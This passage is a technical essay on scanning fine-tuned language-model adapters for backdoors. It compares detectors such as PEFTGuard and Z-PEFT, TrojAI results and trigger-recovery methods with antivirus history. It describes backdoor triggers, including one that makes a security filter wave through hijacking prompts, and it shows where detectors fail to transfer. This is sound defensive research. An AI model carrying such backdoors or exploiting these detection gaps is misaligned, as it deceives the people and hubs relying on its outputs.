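
| Detector | What it reads | Numbers per adapter | Classifier | Training time | Result on familiar attacks |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 20-number detector | Four attention updates in one layer | 20 | Logistic regression | 1.45 minutes (five-number version) | 100% accuracy on three base models |
| Z-PEFT | Query and value updates of every head | 49,152 | Logistic regression | 30.7 minutes | AUC 0.9986 |
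| PEFTGuard | All entries of the query and value updates | 1.07 billion | Convolutional network | 24 hours (stopped at the time limit) | 98–100% accuracy |

Pitzalis and colleagues compared the training times on one machine. The last two rows count numbers for Llama-2-7B. The results in the final column come from different tests, so the table cannot show which detector is most accurate.

All of these detectors are fast enough for a hub. Z-PEFT took 26.8 minutes to extract features from what appears to be a training set of 850 adapters, or about two seconds each. At that speed, one machine could process 3,100 adapters in under two hours. PEFTGuard took about five times as long to score the same test set, so 3,100 adapters would still take less than a day. Training is the bigger problem for PEFTGuard, since 850 adapters in its format take up about 3.3 terabytes of memory. It also needs a new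 classifier whenever the base model's matrices have different dimensions, and a hub hosts many base models.

All three also need backdoored adapters to learn from. The researchers had to make these themselves because nobody has a large collection of real ones, whereas EMBER's malicious examples came from real malware. A weight scanner can only learn the kinds of backdoor its developers thought to build, and scores can drop sharply on kinds they left out.

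### Results from the TrojAI programme

Developers who test their own detector on their own backdoors may unintentionally tune one to the other. TrojAI, which began in 2020, gave the two jobs to different teams. An evaluation team led by NIST, the US standards agency, trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams received a labelled training set for each round of the competition, then submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. NIST ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen, on machines cut off from the internet. Because the teams could not inspect the test models, they could not find a backdoor by hand and adjust their software to detect it.

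Some of the models processed text, while others recognised traffic signs, controlled simulated agents or detected malware. They ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion weights. Reese and colleagues give one weight-analysis system's scores for seven rounds. The system computed simple statistics, such as averages, extremes, matrix norms and singular values, and passed them to a conventional classifier.

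| Round | Task of the scanned models | AUC | Cross-entropy | Running time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
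| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better. A detector that gave every model a 50 percent chance of having a backdoor would score 0.69. In round 18, the system scored 0.97, so its probabilities were worse than guessing 50 percent every time, even though it ranked models somewhat better than chance. The AUC was 0.99 in the first two malware rounds and 0.72 in the third, although the task was nominally the same, so a good result in one round guarantees little about the next.

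Object detection was also hard for the team working on individual weights. Its best AUC in round 13 was 0.56, while the best competing detector reached 0.93 on the same models. The backdoored models could therefore be told apart from clean ones, but these weight statistics did not capture the difference.

Another TrojAI team based its scanner on how a particular backdoor works. An image classifier's final layer has one row of weights for each category it can choose. If a trigger can make the classifier label any image a stop sign, the row for stop signs has to respond to a much wider range of internal patterns than the other rows. In common designs, this gives the row unusually large positive weights, so a scanner can add up each row and test whether one total stands out. This is closer to an antivirus heuristic rule than to a learned classifier, because the developers can say in advance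 what they expect to find and why. This method has no obvious counterpart for a language model that writes whole sentences.

Model size was a more general difficulty. Reese and colleagues held the dataset and trigger type fixed and found that detection got worse as models got larger. Their explanation is that a small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor has to change some weights a lot, while a large network can produce the same behaviour through many slight changes that each look like ordinary variation. This is evidence against the hypothesis that backdoors concentrate the change, or at least suggests that they need not do so in a network with enough spare capacity.

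Reese and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because size was not the only thing that changed. Larger models yield more measurements, and a classifier with more measurements needs more training examples. The architectures also differed, and backdoors may be easier to see in some than in others. Large language models made the shortage of examples worse because they are expensive to train. The April 2024 round had 12 of them for training and 12 for testing, while an earlier round of small text classifiers had 1,656 for training. None of the seven rounds in the table involved a large language model, so the scores of 0.99 are weak evidence of how well detection works on the models people now download most. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT both did well on adapters for models with 7 billion weights or more, which is some evidence that size alone doesn't prevent detection. However, they had hundreds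 of examples made with the same recipe and a known base model to compare with.

### Naming the trigger word

Every detector so far returns a score and leaves the operator to work out what, if anything, is wrong with the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that tries to recover part of the trigger. It uses the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, needs no backdoored examples, and never runs the suspect model.

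In Khilar's main example, the model answers questions about capital cities, and the user often suggests a wrong answer. Both the clean and backdoored versions correct the user, but the backdoored version agrees with whatever the user suggested if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". A tester would have to guess that phrase to trigger the backdoor.

To react to a word, the model needs some layer that treats the word differently from others. Khilar therefore asks how much the fine-tune has changed each layer's response to each token in the vocabulary. The calculation starts with the difference between the suspect's weights and those of one clean fine-tune, D. (This is slightly different from ΔW, where the base model is subtracted.) For token k at a given layer, the raw score is

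$$
\sigma(k)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert D_i\,x_k\rVert
$$

where D₁ to Dₘ are the differences in the matrices that receive the layer's input, and x_k is the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that layer. (The σ here is a score and not a singular value.) Multiplying x_k by D gives the change in the layer's response to that token, and the double bars measure its size.

The scanner has to compute x_k because a token's representation changes as it moves through the layers. Khilar runs the base model on each token after five neutral sentence openings and averages the results. This takes under 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the scanner can reuse the averages for every later fine-tune of that base. The user already trusts the base model, so running it adds no new risk.

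On their own, the raw scores are nearly useless. Some tokens get high scores in every fine-tune because of how the base model represents them. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar's remedy is to compare each token with its own normal range:

$$
z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of that token's score when the suspect is replaced by one clean fine-tune and another is subtracted from it. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9.0, with a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3.0, with a clean average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, its z is 5. The correction therefore ranks "ledger" above "the", even though its raw score is lower. In one comparison on three backdoors, the method found the trigger in all three with this correction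 and in none without it.

The scanner repeats the calculation at several places in the early layers and keeps each token's highest z. It then discards punctuation and short fragments and reports the top remaining token. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, that token was "ledger", out of 49,152 candidates. The training data also included decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases could have returned one of those instead.

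Khilar finalized the procedure before testing it on new triggers, so the result is more convincing than a score on the examples used for development. The procedure identified a real part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These base models have quite different architectures, so the method does not seem to depend on a particular one. It also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves them out of the count because they had learned the underlying task poorly.

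Fourteen models is a small sample, and they share only six trigger phrases. Even if the models were independent, a perfect record would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 19 percent. All the experiments used one synthetic task and models of at most about half a billion weights. One example in eight contained the trigger, compared with the 1 to 5 percent that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used, and a rarer trigger might leave a fainter trace. The method would also miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words, because its filter discards them, and an attacker who knows the formula can train the model to keep the trigger from ranking first.

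Khilar made the task harder by freezing the table that gives each token its initial representation, so the fine-tune could not change it. Earlier methods had found trigger words by looking for unusual changes in that table.

Khilar tested whether the scanned weights carry out the backdoor by restoring each one to its value in the base model. The backdoor still succeeded on 97 percent of triggered prompts. Further tests placed the behaviour in roughly the first eight layers, with enough duplication that restoring any four neighbouring layers did not remove it. The high score therefore reflects a recognisable change that training the model to react to "ledger" made in the scanned weights, but the model doesn't need that change to react.

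Antivirus signatures can work on the same basis, since the bytes that identify a malicious program need not be the ones that do the harm. A scanner that works this way can therefore flag a model that no longer misbehaves. In one of Khilar's Qwen models, further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the scanner still ranked the trigger first. A hub using this method also could not disable a working backdoor by resetting the weights that the scanner used to detect it.

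## Whether a detector built on one training method catches others

A malware signature based on harmless bytes works only as long as new malware contains those bytes. A weight scanner has the same weakness if it detects a side effect of how a backdoor was trained rather than the backdoor itself. Published tests suggest that this happens often. A detector can be almost perfect on adapters trained with a method very similar to the one it was built on, yet completely wrong on adapters trained with a slightly less similar method.

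### Signature overfitting

In the early 1990s, antivirus analysts picked signatures by hand, looking for a run of bytes that appeared in every copy of a virus and was unlikely to appear in a legitimate program. Kephart and Arnold's *Automatic Extraction of Computer Virus Signatures* (1994) described software that did this automatically. The software compared copies of a virus to find the bytes that stayed the same, then used statistics from a large collection of ordinary programs to choose a sequence that would rarely cause a false alarm. The sequence did not have to be related to the damage the virus did.

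Matching malware by its bytes kept false alarms down, but a variant that did the same damage with different bytes could get through. In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) rewrote known malware without changing its behaviour and ran three popular commercial scanners on the results. They judged the scanners' resilience "very poor".

Learned classifiers can make the same mistake, and it is harder to notice because nobody chooses which features they rely on. Arp, Quiring, Pendlebury and colleagues give an example from Android malware in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022). Researchers often take most of their clean apps from Google's app store and many of their malicious ones from elsewhere. In a classifier trained on such data, the web address of Google's store was among the five features that most strongly indicated a clean app. The classifier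 had partly learned where an app came from, which doesn't help it detect malware in Google's store.

Signature overfitting occurs when a detector learns incidental features of the samples it was built on instead of what makes them harmful. The usual test can't reveal this because it uses new examples from the same collection, which share those features.

A detector trained on one collection of backdoored adapters may miss adapters made another way, since one team usually makes the whole collection with the same scripts. In PADBench, the collection used for PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of the training examples for every attack. A more demanding test leaves one kind of adapter out of the detector's training and then tests the detector on it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not do this for their 20-number detector, and list stronger shifts between training and test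 data as future work.

### From LoRA to its relatives

Several variants of LoRA also produce a low-rank update but train it differently. QLoRA keeps the base model compressed to four bits per weight during training. LoRA+ trains the two thin matrices at different learning rates, and DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately. AdaLoRA adjusts the rank of each update during training, giving higher ranks to the matrices that matter most for the task.

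Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on all five kinds. Pitzalis and colleagues gave Z-PEFT an easier task, training it on four kinds and testing it on the fifth.

| Kind of adapter tested | PEFTGuard trained on LoRA: accuracy | PEFTGuard trained on LoRA: AUC | Z-PEFT trained on the other four kinds: AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LoRA | 100% (familiar) | 1.000 | 0.996 |
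| QLoRA | 100% | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| LoRA+ | 99.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DoRA | 99.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AdaLoRA | 50.0% | 0.000 | 0.263 |

An AUC of 0.000 means that every clean AdaLoRA adapter scored higher than every backdoored one. Suppose three clean adapters score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and two backdoored ones score 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector labels all five clean. Lowering the threshold makes the results worse, because the detector flags the clean adapters first. PEFTGuard seems to have given every AdaLoRA adapter the same label, since a detector with a completely reversed ranking can get 50 percent accuracy on an evenly split test set only by doing that.

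Anyone who knew that the ranking was reversed could flip the scores to correct it. But discovering the reversal takes labelled AdaLoRA examples, and someone who has those can train on them instead. PEFTGuard reached 100 percent accuracy on AdaLoRA when trained only on AdaLoRA adapters, and Z-PEFT reached an AUC of 1.000 when its training set included some. So AdaLoRA backdoors leave a trace in the weights, but it differs from the one the detectors learned from the other methods.

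Both teams suspect AdaLoRA's changing rank. Pitzalis and colleagues examined which measurements contributed most to the scores of a Z-PEFT detector trained on all five kinds. For AdaLoRA adapters it was the stable rank,

$$
r_s=\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2},
$$

which estimates how many directions carry most of the update. The invented update with singular values (4, 3, 2, 1) has a stable rank of 30/16, or about 1.9, while the one with (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5) has a stable rank of about 1.0. AdaLoRA drops weak directions whether or not the adapter has a backdoor, so a clean adapter might end up with the uneven spectrum that the detector associates with backdoors. That would explain why clean adapters score high, though not why backdoored ones score lower still.

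Rank alone is unlikely to be the cause. PADBench's AdaLoRA adapters have a rank of 8, but PEFTGuard was 98.7 percent accurate on rank-8 LoRA adapters after training only on rank-256 ones.

### Unfamiliar attacks

A hub can read an adapter's type from its configuration file and disregard the detector's score if the detector wasn't trained on that type, but it has no similar warning when the attack is unfamiliar.

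Sun and colleagues tested this with four PADBench attacks on a model that sorts news articles by topic. The table labels each attack by its trigger and gives accuracy, then AUC, for each combination.

| Trained on | Tested on rare word | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on grammar | Tested on style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare word | 100% / 1.000 | 50.0% / 0.670 | 50.0% / 0.722 | 50.0% / 0.662 |
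| Fixed sentence | 54.3% / 0.851 | 98.3% / 0.996 | 54.3% / 0.892 | 64.3% / 0.965 |
| Grammar | 56.7% / 0.828 | 61.3% / 0.845 | 99.3% / 0.998 | 95.3% / 0.986 |
| Style | 50.0% / 0.795 | 50.0% / 0.718 | 50.0% / 0.849 | 100% / 1.000 |

In 11 of the 12 transfers to a new attack, accuracy was below 65 percent, yet the AUC never fell to 0.5. The detector trained on fixed sentences ranked the style backdoors almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.965, but its accuracy was only 64 percent. This can happen when the scores of an unfamiliar attack all shift in one direction. If the backdoored adapters score 0.40 and 0.35 and the clean ones 0.10 and 0.05, the ranking is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 misses both backdoored adapters.

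A misplaced threshold is easier to fix than a bad ranking, because a hub could set the threshold from the scores of ordinary uploads, without any examples of the new attack. This would help the detector trained on fixed sentences much more than the one trained on rare words, whose ranking of style backdoors was close to random.

The results also depend on which attack the detector is trained on. A detector trained on the grammar attack was 95 percent accurate on the style attack, perhaps because both rewrite the whole text instead of inserting something into it. But a detector trained on the style attack was 50 percent accurate on the grammar attack. How similar two attacks seem to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector trained on one will catch the other.

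The obvious remedy is to train on several attacks. When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on three attacks and tested it on the fourth, accuracy rose to between 90 and 95 percent. But they also added a training objective that pulls adapters with the same label together and pushes adapters with different labels apart, and they averaged the weights of three separately trained classifiers. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the extra attacks.

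Pitzalis and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Z-PEFT, PEFTGuard and the five-number version of the 20-number detector. They stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, when it had been through the data almost three times. The original PEFTGuard results belong next to theirs. The table gives only AUCs, because the accuracies in the time-limited comparison again depend on knowing how many adapters were backdoored:

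| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, original study | Five-number detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| Grammar | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| Style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Mean AUC | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

Z-PEFT is clearly better under the time limit. When PEFTGuard used its own training method without that limit, it scored slightly higher than Z-PEFT on average (0.963 versus 0.943), but this gap means little because the two studies may have divided the adapters differently. Z-PEFT's main advantage is that it trains in half an hour.

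The five-number detector's mean of 0.468 is weak evidence about transfer, because this version also did badly on most of the attacks it was trained on and so had little detection ability to transfer.

A hub needs a low false positive rate, and at that rate a detector with an average AUC of 0.943 may miss many backdoored adapters. If the scores of clean and backdoored adapters follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.943 puts the centres of the curves about 2.2 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1 percent of clean adapters would then catch about 47 percent of the backdoored ones. At an AUC of 0.840, it would catch about 18 percent. These figures are rough because real scores may not follow normal curves, but they show that a detector can become much less useful when its AUC falls from 1.00 to 0.94.

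Z-PEFT did much worse on one unfamiliar attack in a larger experiment, whose training set covered several tasks, attacks and adapter types. The attack, called Alpaca, makes a chat model produce toxic text when the prompt contains the odd word "SolidGoldMagikarp". When Pitzalis and colleagues left Alpaca out of the training set, the AUC on it was 0.635, even though the set included other attacks triggered by an odd word and another attack that produces toxic text. When they included Alpaca examples, the AUC on new ones was 1.000.

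Adding variety doesn't always help. Averaged over the four news attacks, training on three was no better than picking the best detector trained on one (0.943 against about 0.945), although a hub could not know in advance which one to pick. In another test, the team left all rank-256 adapters for one attack out of the training set. The AUC was 0.9999 when the training set contained only that attack at other ranks, but 0.887 when it also contained other attacks, tasks and adapter types. A single linear classifier may have to compromise between marks that point in different directions.

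TrojAI found something similar in image classifiers. Reese and colleagues analysed 96 detectors from the September 2022 round, all of which had passed a minimum standard. Some triggers in that round applied a photo filter to the whole image, while others added a small shape. The detectors' accuracy dropped by more than 20 percent on backdoored models with no filter trigger, even though the teams knew both kinds of trigger were in use.

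### Larger models and other model families

PEFTGuard needs a separate classifier for each matrix size, so Sun and colleagues shrank the updates of different models to a common size and trained one classifier on all of them. Detection remained strong on those models, but they leave open whether it would work on a model outside the training set. Z-PEFT also scored at least 0.99 on five base models, but each time it was trained on adapters from the base model being tested, so neither result is evidence that a detector transfers to base models it wasn't trained on.

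Travis Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* is more informative because it repeats one experiment on three base models. The adapters turn a language model into a security filter that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The backdoored adapters label any prompt harmless if it begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to an internet standard. On ordinary prompts, they are as accurate as clean adapters.

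The most successful weight statistic measures how unevenly an adapter spreads its changes across the model. For each matrix i, with d rows and k columns, it starts with the typical size of an entry in the update:

$$
n_i=\frac{\lVert B_iA_i\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_i k_i}}
$$

The double bars with the subscript F mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The statistic is the standard deviation of the n values over all the matrices. On Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, it was higher for all 30 backdoored adapters than for any of the four clean ones. It failed on the other two base models:

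| Statistic (AUC) | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 1 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spread of update sizes across matrices | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average update size | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average update size, feed-forward matrices only | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Attention updates relative to feed-forward updates | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.778 |
| Average spectral entropy | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
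| Clean / backdoored adapters | 4 / 30 | 4 / 19 | 3 / 3 |

The feed-forward matrices process each token separately, between the attention steps. On the 7-billion-weight model, none of the 19 statistics in the study had an AUC above 0.70. The best one caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that passed all the clean ones.

With 15 poisoned training examples, the backdoors worked on 96 percent of triggered prompts on the larger model, compared with 31 percent on the smaller one. But the trace in the weights was fainter on the larger model. Poisoning raised the main statistic by about 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller model, and by only about a quarter of a standard deviation on the larger one.

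Most of the variation in scores on the larger model came from the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of its training examples. Adapters with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of 0.00001), whether or not they had a backdoor, and those with seed 2 scored between 6.14 and 6.38. The statistic therefore separated the two seeds perfectly but distinguished backdoored adapters from clean ones little better than chance. The Android classifier that learned which store an app came from had a similar problem, except that here the irrelevant difference obscures the signs of a backdoor instead of being mistaken for them.

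The perfect scores on Llama deserve less weight. A meaningless statistic would rank all three backdoored adapters above all three clean ones one time in 20 by chance, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from. The average update size is more believable than most because it was also higher for backdoored adapters on the small Qwen model. Still, anyone setting up a scanner for a fourth base model would need new examples to find out which statistic works there, if any does.

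The backdoors also differed between base models trained on the same data. The small Qwen model learned to react to "RFC". At the highest level of poisoning, other RFC references triggered the backdoor 96 percent of the time, while similar references to other standards triggered it 17 percent of the time. The Llama model learned to react to "per" instead. In the two adapters with the strongest backdoors, the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked 85 to 90 percent of the time, because the tokenizer starts "perfunctory" with the same token as "per". Lelle doesn't know why the models learned different words. A detector built on one model has to recognise a different rule, as well as different weights, to work on the other.

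The study also casts doubt on the idea that backdoors concentrate each update in a few directions. On the small Qwen model, measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. The poisoned adapters had slightly larger updates overall, by about 2 to 3 percent on average in the feed-forward matrices and 0.4 to 1.4 percent in the attention matrices.

The three main adapter detectors read only attention matrices, so they may miss backdoors that depend mainly on other matrices. Lelle tested which matrices one backdoor depended on by running the adapter on triggered prompts and replacing parts of its internal activity with a clean adapter's. Replacing the output of one type of feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers cut the backdoor's success from 73 percent to 3 percent. The same replacement for the attention value matrices never brought it below 47 percent. The test covered only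 one pair of adapters, and a detector can still find traces of a backdoor in matrices that contribute little to it. But PADBench contains only query and value updates, so results on it can't show how PEFTGuard or Z-PEFT would handle adapters that also change the feed-forward matrices. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

At least one paper, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), reports better transfer. Its detection of adapters that make image generators produce child sexual abuse material carried over between base models. These adapters presumably learned mainly to produce such images, so that behavior may account for far more of the weight difference than a backdoor hidden in an otherwise useful adapter.

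Reese and colleagues conclude from TrojAI that a technique that works on image models often fails on language models, and that moving to a new domain took the teams significant work. Even within one round, the accuracy of some detectors depended heavily on the scanned model's architecture. One team's detectors averaged 95 percent accuracy on ResNet-50, a common image network, and 67 percent on MobileNet v2, a smaller one.

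### A behavioural test on the same adapters

Lelle also tested the adapters by running them. The test puts each of about 20 phrases in front of 60 known hijacking attempts and records how often the adapter calls the attempt harmless. If r is that rate for a given phrase, the main score is the gap between the highest rate and the average:

$$
\text{gap}=\max_p r_p-\frac1m\sum_{p=1}^{m}r_p
$$

For one adapter with a half-working backdoor, the highest rate was 0.53 and the average was 0.09, so the gap was 0.44. Clean adapters rarely change their answer because of an irrelevant phrase, so their gaps are close to zero. Lelle set the threshold at 0.025, the largest gap among four clean adapters on the small Qwen model.

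That threshold worked on the other base models without adjustment. The phrases did not include the exact trigger but did include other RFC references. On the larger Qwen model, the clean adapter had a gap of 0.016, and six backdoored ones had gaps between 0.38 and 0.85. On Llama, the clean adapter had a gap of 0.012, and the three backdoored ones had gaps between 0.17 and 0.60. One threshold could serve for all three models, probably because a rate of wrong answers means the same thing on any base model, while the normal size of a weight update varies from model to model.

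These figures overstate how dependable the test is. The comparison included only one clean adapter for each of the two new base models. With 60 prompts, one wrong answer changes a rate by about 0.017, so two wrong answers after the same phrase can push a clean adapter past the threshold. This seems to have happened in a later experiment on the small Qwen model, where a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031.

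The detector also needs test phrases reasonably close to the trigger. On the small Qwen model, removing every test phrase that mentioned an RFC reduced the backdoored adapters caught from 30 out of 30 to 25, with no false alarms among the four clean ones. Those 25 were partly luck, because the strongest backdoors also reacted slightly to other technical references. Lelle then trained adapters with a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which produced no such spillover. Without a similar phrase in the test, the three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for the clean one. The average rate was a little more useful and would have caught two of the three.

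The behavioural test transfers well between base models but badly between triggers. It also relies on the adapter's narrow purpose, because the tester already knows that calling a hijacking attempt harmless is wrong. A general chat adapter could misbehave in many ways that such a test would not count.

### Rank, learning rate and other settings

Two uploaders can use the same method on the same base model and still choose different settings. The rank is the easiest of these to check. Lelle trained adapters of rank 8 and 32 on the small Qwen model and applied the weight threshold from rank 16, which was 1.052 in the units of this table:

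| Rank | Clean adapters (× 0.0001) | Backdoored adapters (× 0.0001) | Clean flagged | Backdoored flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

At every rank, the backdoored adapters score higher than the clean ones. But changing the rank changes the score much more than adding a backdoor does, so a single threshold misses every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flags every adapter, including the clean ones, at rank 32. The configuration file gives the rank, so a hub could use a separate threshold for each rank if it had clean adapters of that rank to set the threshold with.

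The larger detectors work much better across different ranks. After training on rank 256 alone, PEFTGuard was at least 96 percent accurate at eight other ranks from 8 to 2,048. Z-PEFT's AUC was at least 0.96 for every rank that Pitzalis and colleagues left out of a set of otherwise similar adapters. Some of Z-PEFT's measurements, such as concentration and entropy, don't change when the whole update is scaled up or down, which may help. PEFTGuard reads the raw entries, which do change, so its success is harder to explain.

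Khilar found that the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, could make a clean model look backdoored. Published files do not always include this rate. Khilar's method names a likely trigger word, and it can also flag a model whose highest token score exceeds any in a set of clean models. In a test with six clean models, it wrongly flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their scores were only 5 and 6 percent above the threshold, but the earlier tests, which had no false alarms, included only models trained at the usual rate.

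The smaller change to the weights probably produced a higher score because the method subtracts a clean fine-tune from the suspect, and clean fine-tunes share much of their change. If two clean fine-tunes move a weight by 4.1 and 3.9, subtracting the second from the first leaves only 0.2. If the suspect's gentler training moved that weight by 1.0, subtracting 3.9 leaves −2.9, which the scanner may treat as unusual.

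Khilar corrected for this by rescaling the suspect's weight difference before the subtraction, so that its size in each part of the model matched the typical size among clean fine-tunes. False alarms fell from two of six clean models to none, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in that run. The correction lowered the score of one backdoored model, trained at twice the usual learning rate, from 23 times the threshold to 11 times. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, but the correction addresses a plausible cause of the false alarms and doesn't require the hub to know the learning rate.

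The method still named the trigger when the learning rate changed, succeeding on both backdoored models trained at a quarter of the usual rate and both trained at double the usual rate. Khilar compares tokens within a single model to name the trigger, but has to compare different models to decide whether to flag one. The second comparison is more sensitive to differences in training.

Evidence from TrojAI suggests that training settings affect the accuracy of many kinds of detector. Reese and colleagues analysed 70 detectors from ten teams in the August 2022 round on object detection. Average accuracy was 94 percent on models trained for fewer than four passes through the data and 75 percent on the rest. It was 85 percent on models with learning rates above 0.0000003 and 68 percent on those at or below it. These settings can vary together, so the figures don't isolate the effect of either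 one. Some of the detectors also ran the models instead of reading their weights. In the image-classification round a month later, models with higher learning rates were slightly harder to judge, so a developer could not have predicted that round's weak spots from the earlier one.

The evaluators also tried to run detectors from earlier rounds on the September 2022 models, but the detectors could not load them because PyTorch had changed. A hub that keeps the same scanner for years would have to solve this compatibility problem before the scanner's accuracy mattered.

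### Beyond adapters and poisoned examples

These tests cover a fairly narrow range of training methods. PEFTGuard, Z-PEFT and Lelle's statistics apply to adapters that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples. Khilar's method applies to full fine-tunes that also learned a backdoor from poisoned examples. None of the four studies trains a detector on adapters and tests it on full fine-tunes, or the reverse.

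The experiments also don't test transfer to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers; reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores for its own answers; or direct editing of the weights. A backdoor made in one of these ways might leave a familiar trace, but the AdaLoRA results are a reason not to assume so, because AdaLoRA differs from LoRA much less than these methods do and still reversed the ranking.

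## When the same behaviour takes a different form

A detector can miss a familiar attack because two files can look very different and do exactly the same thing. Antivirus companies have dealt with this problem since the late 1980s, but their main solution depends on a property of programs that model weights don't have.

### Packers and polymorphic viruses

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores the program when the user starts it. Fabrice Bellard's LZEXE did this for DOS programs in 1989 to save disk space, and UPX, from 1998, is still popular. A packed file contains few of the original bytes, so a signature taken from the original program usually doesn't match it.

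Virus writers used the same idea to hide. Cascade, a virus from 1987, encrypted most of its code, but scanners could still look for the routine that decrypted it. In 1990 Mark Washburn's 1260 virus varied that routine too. A program is called polymorphic if its form changes from copy to copy while its behaviour stays the same. Around 1992 a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, which made other people's viruses polymorphic.

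Antivirus developers responded with emulation. The scanner ran the start of a suspicious program on a simulated processor, waited for the program to decrypt itself, and then searched the simulated memory for ordinary signatures. Unpacking tools work similarly. Later, metamorphic viruses rewrote their whole code in each copy, so an emulator had no fixed original to expose. To counter these viruses, a scanner could match on behaviour or normalise the code, for example by removing useless instructions. In 2005 Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues described a detector that recognised a harmful routine by its effect on the computer's memory, even if the instructions had changed.

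### Honest software uses packers too

Software companies also pack programs, often to protect their code from copying. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) showed in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* that this causes problems for learned classifiers. In files from a security company's customers, they found packing in about 75 percent of malicious programs and as many as 50 percent of benign ones.

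The team assembled 50,724 Windows programs: 33,681 packed and malicious, 12,647 packed and benign, and 4,396 unpacked and benign. It then ran all of them through nine existing packers and one of its own, producing 341,444 more files. The classifiers used 56,543 static features, such as imported functions and short byte sequences.

A classifier trained on packed malware and unpacked benign programs wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of new unpacked benign programs but 23.4 percent of packed benign programs, because it had partly learned to detect packing. In a more extreme test, the team trained on benign programs from one group of packers and malicious programs from another, then swapped the groups for testing. Accuracy was between 0.01 and 12.57 percent, so the classifier mostly reversed the labels, much as PEFTGuard ranked AdaLoRA adapters in reverse.

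In one series of tests, adding packed benign programs to the training set cut the false positive rate on packed programs from 99.8 to 16.0 percent. Packers often leave parts of a file untouched, and the classifier could use those parts even though many had nothing to do with harmful behaviour. The classifier did less well on packers missing from the training set. When the team left each of the nine packers out of training in turn, the false positive rate was between 5 and 17 percent for six of them, but 44, 47 and 83 percent for the other three.

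The team's own packer encrypted the entire program. A classifier trained on its output was still 73 percent accurate, but only because the benign programs in the collection tended to be larger. Accuracy fell to 50 percent when the team removed file size and overall randomness and used a balanced sample to choose the other measurements.

Commercial products made the same mistake. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with Themida, a commercial packer, and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten antivirus tools flagged 564 of them as malicious.

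Quantized and merged models are a hub's closest equivalent to legitimate software that has been packed. If a scanner's clean training examples are all plain adapters and its backdoored ones include merged models, the scanner may learn to flag merging. To avoid this, its developers need clean and backdoored examples of every form that uploaders commonly use.

### Swapping two neurons

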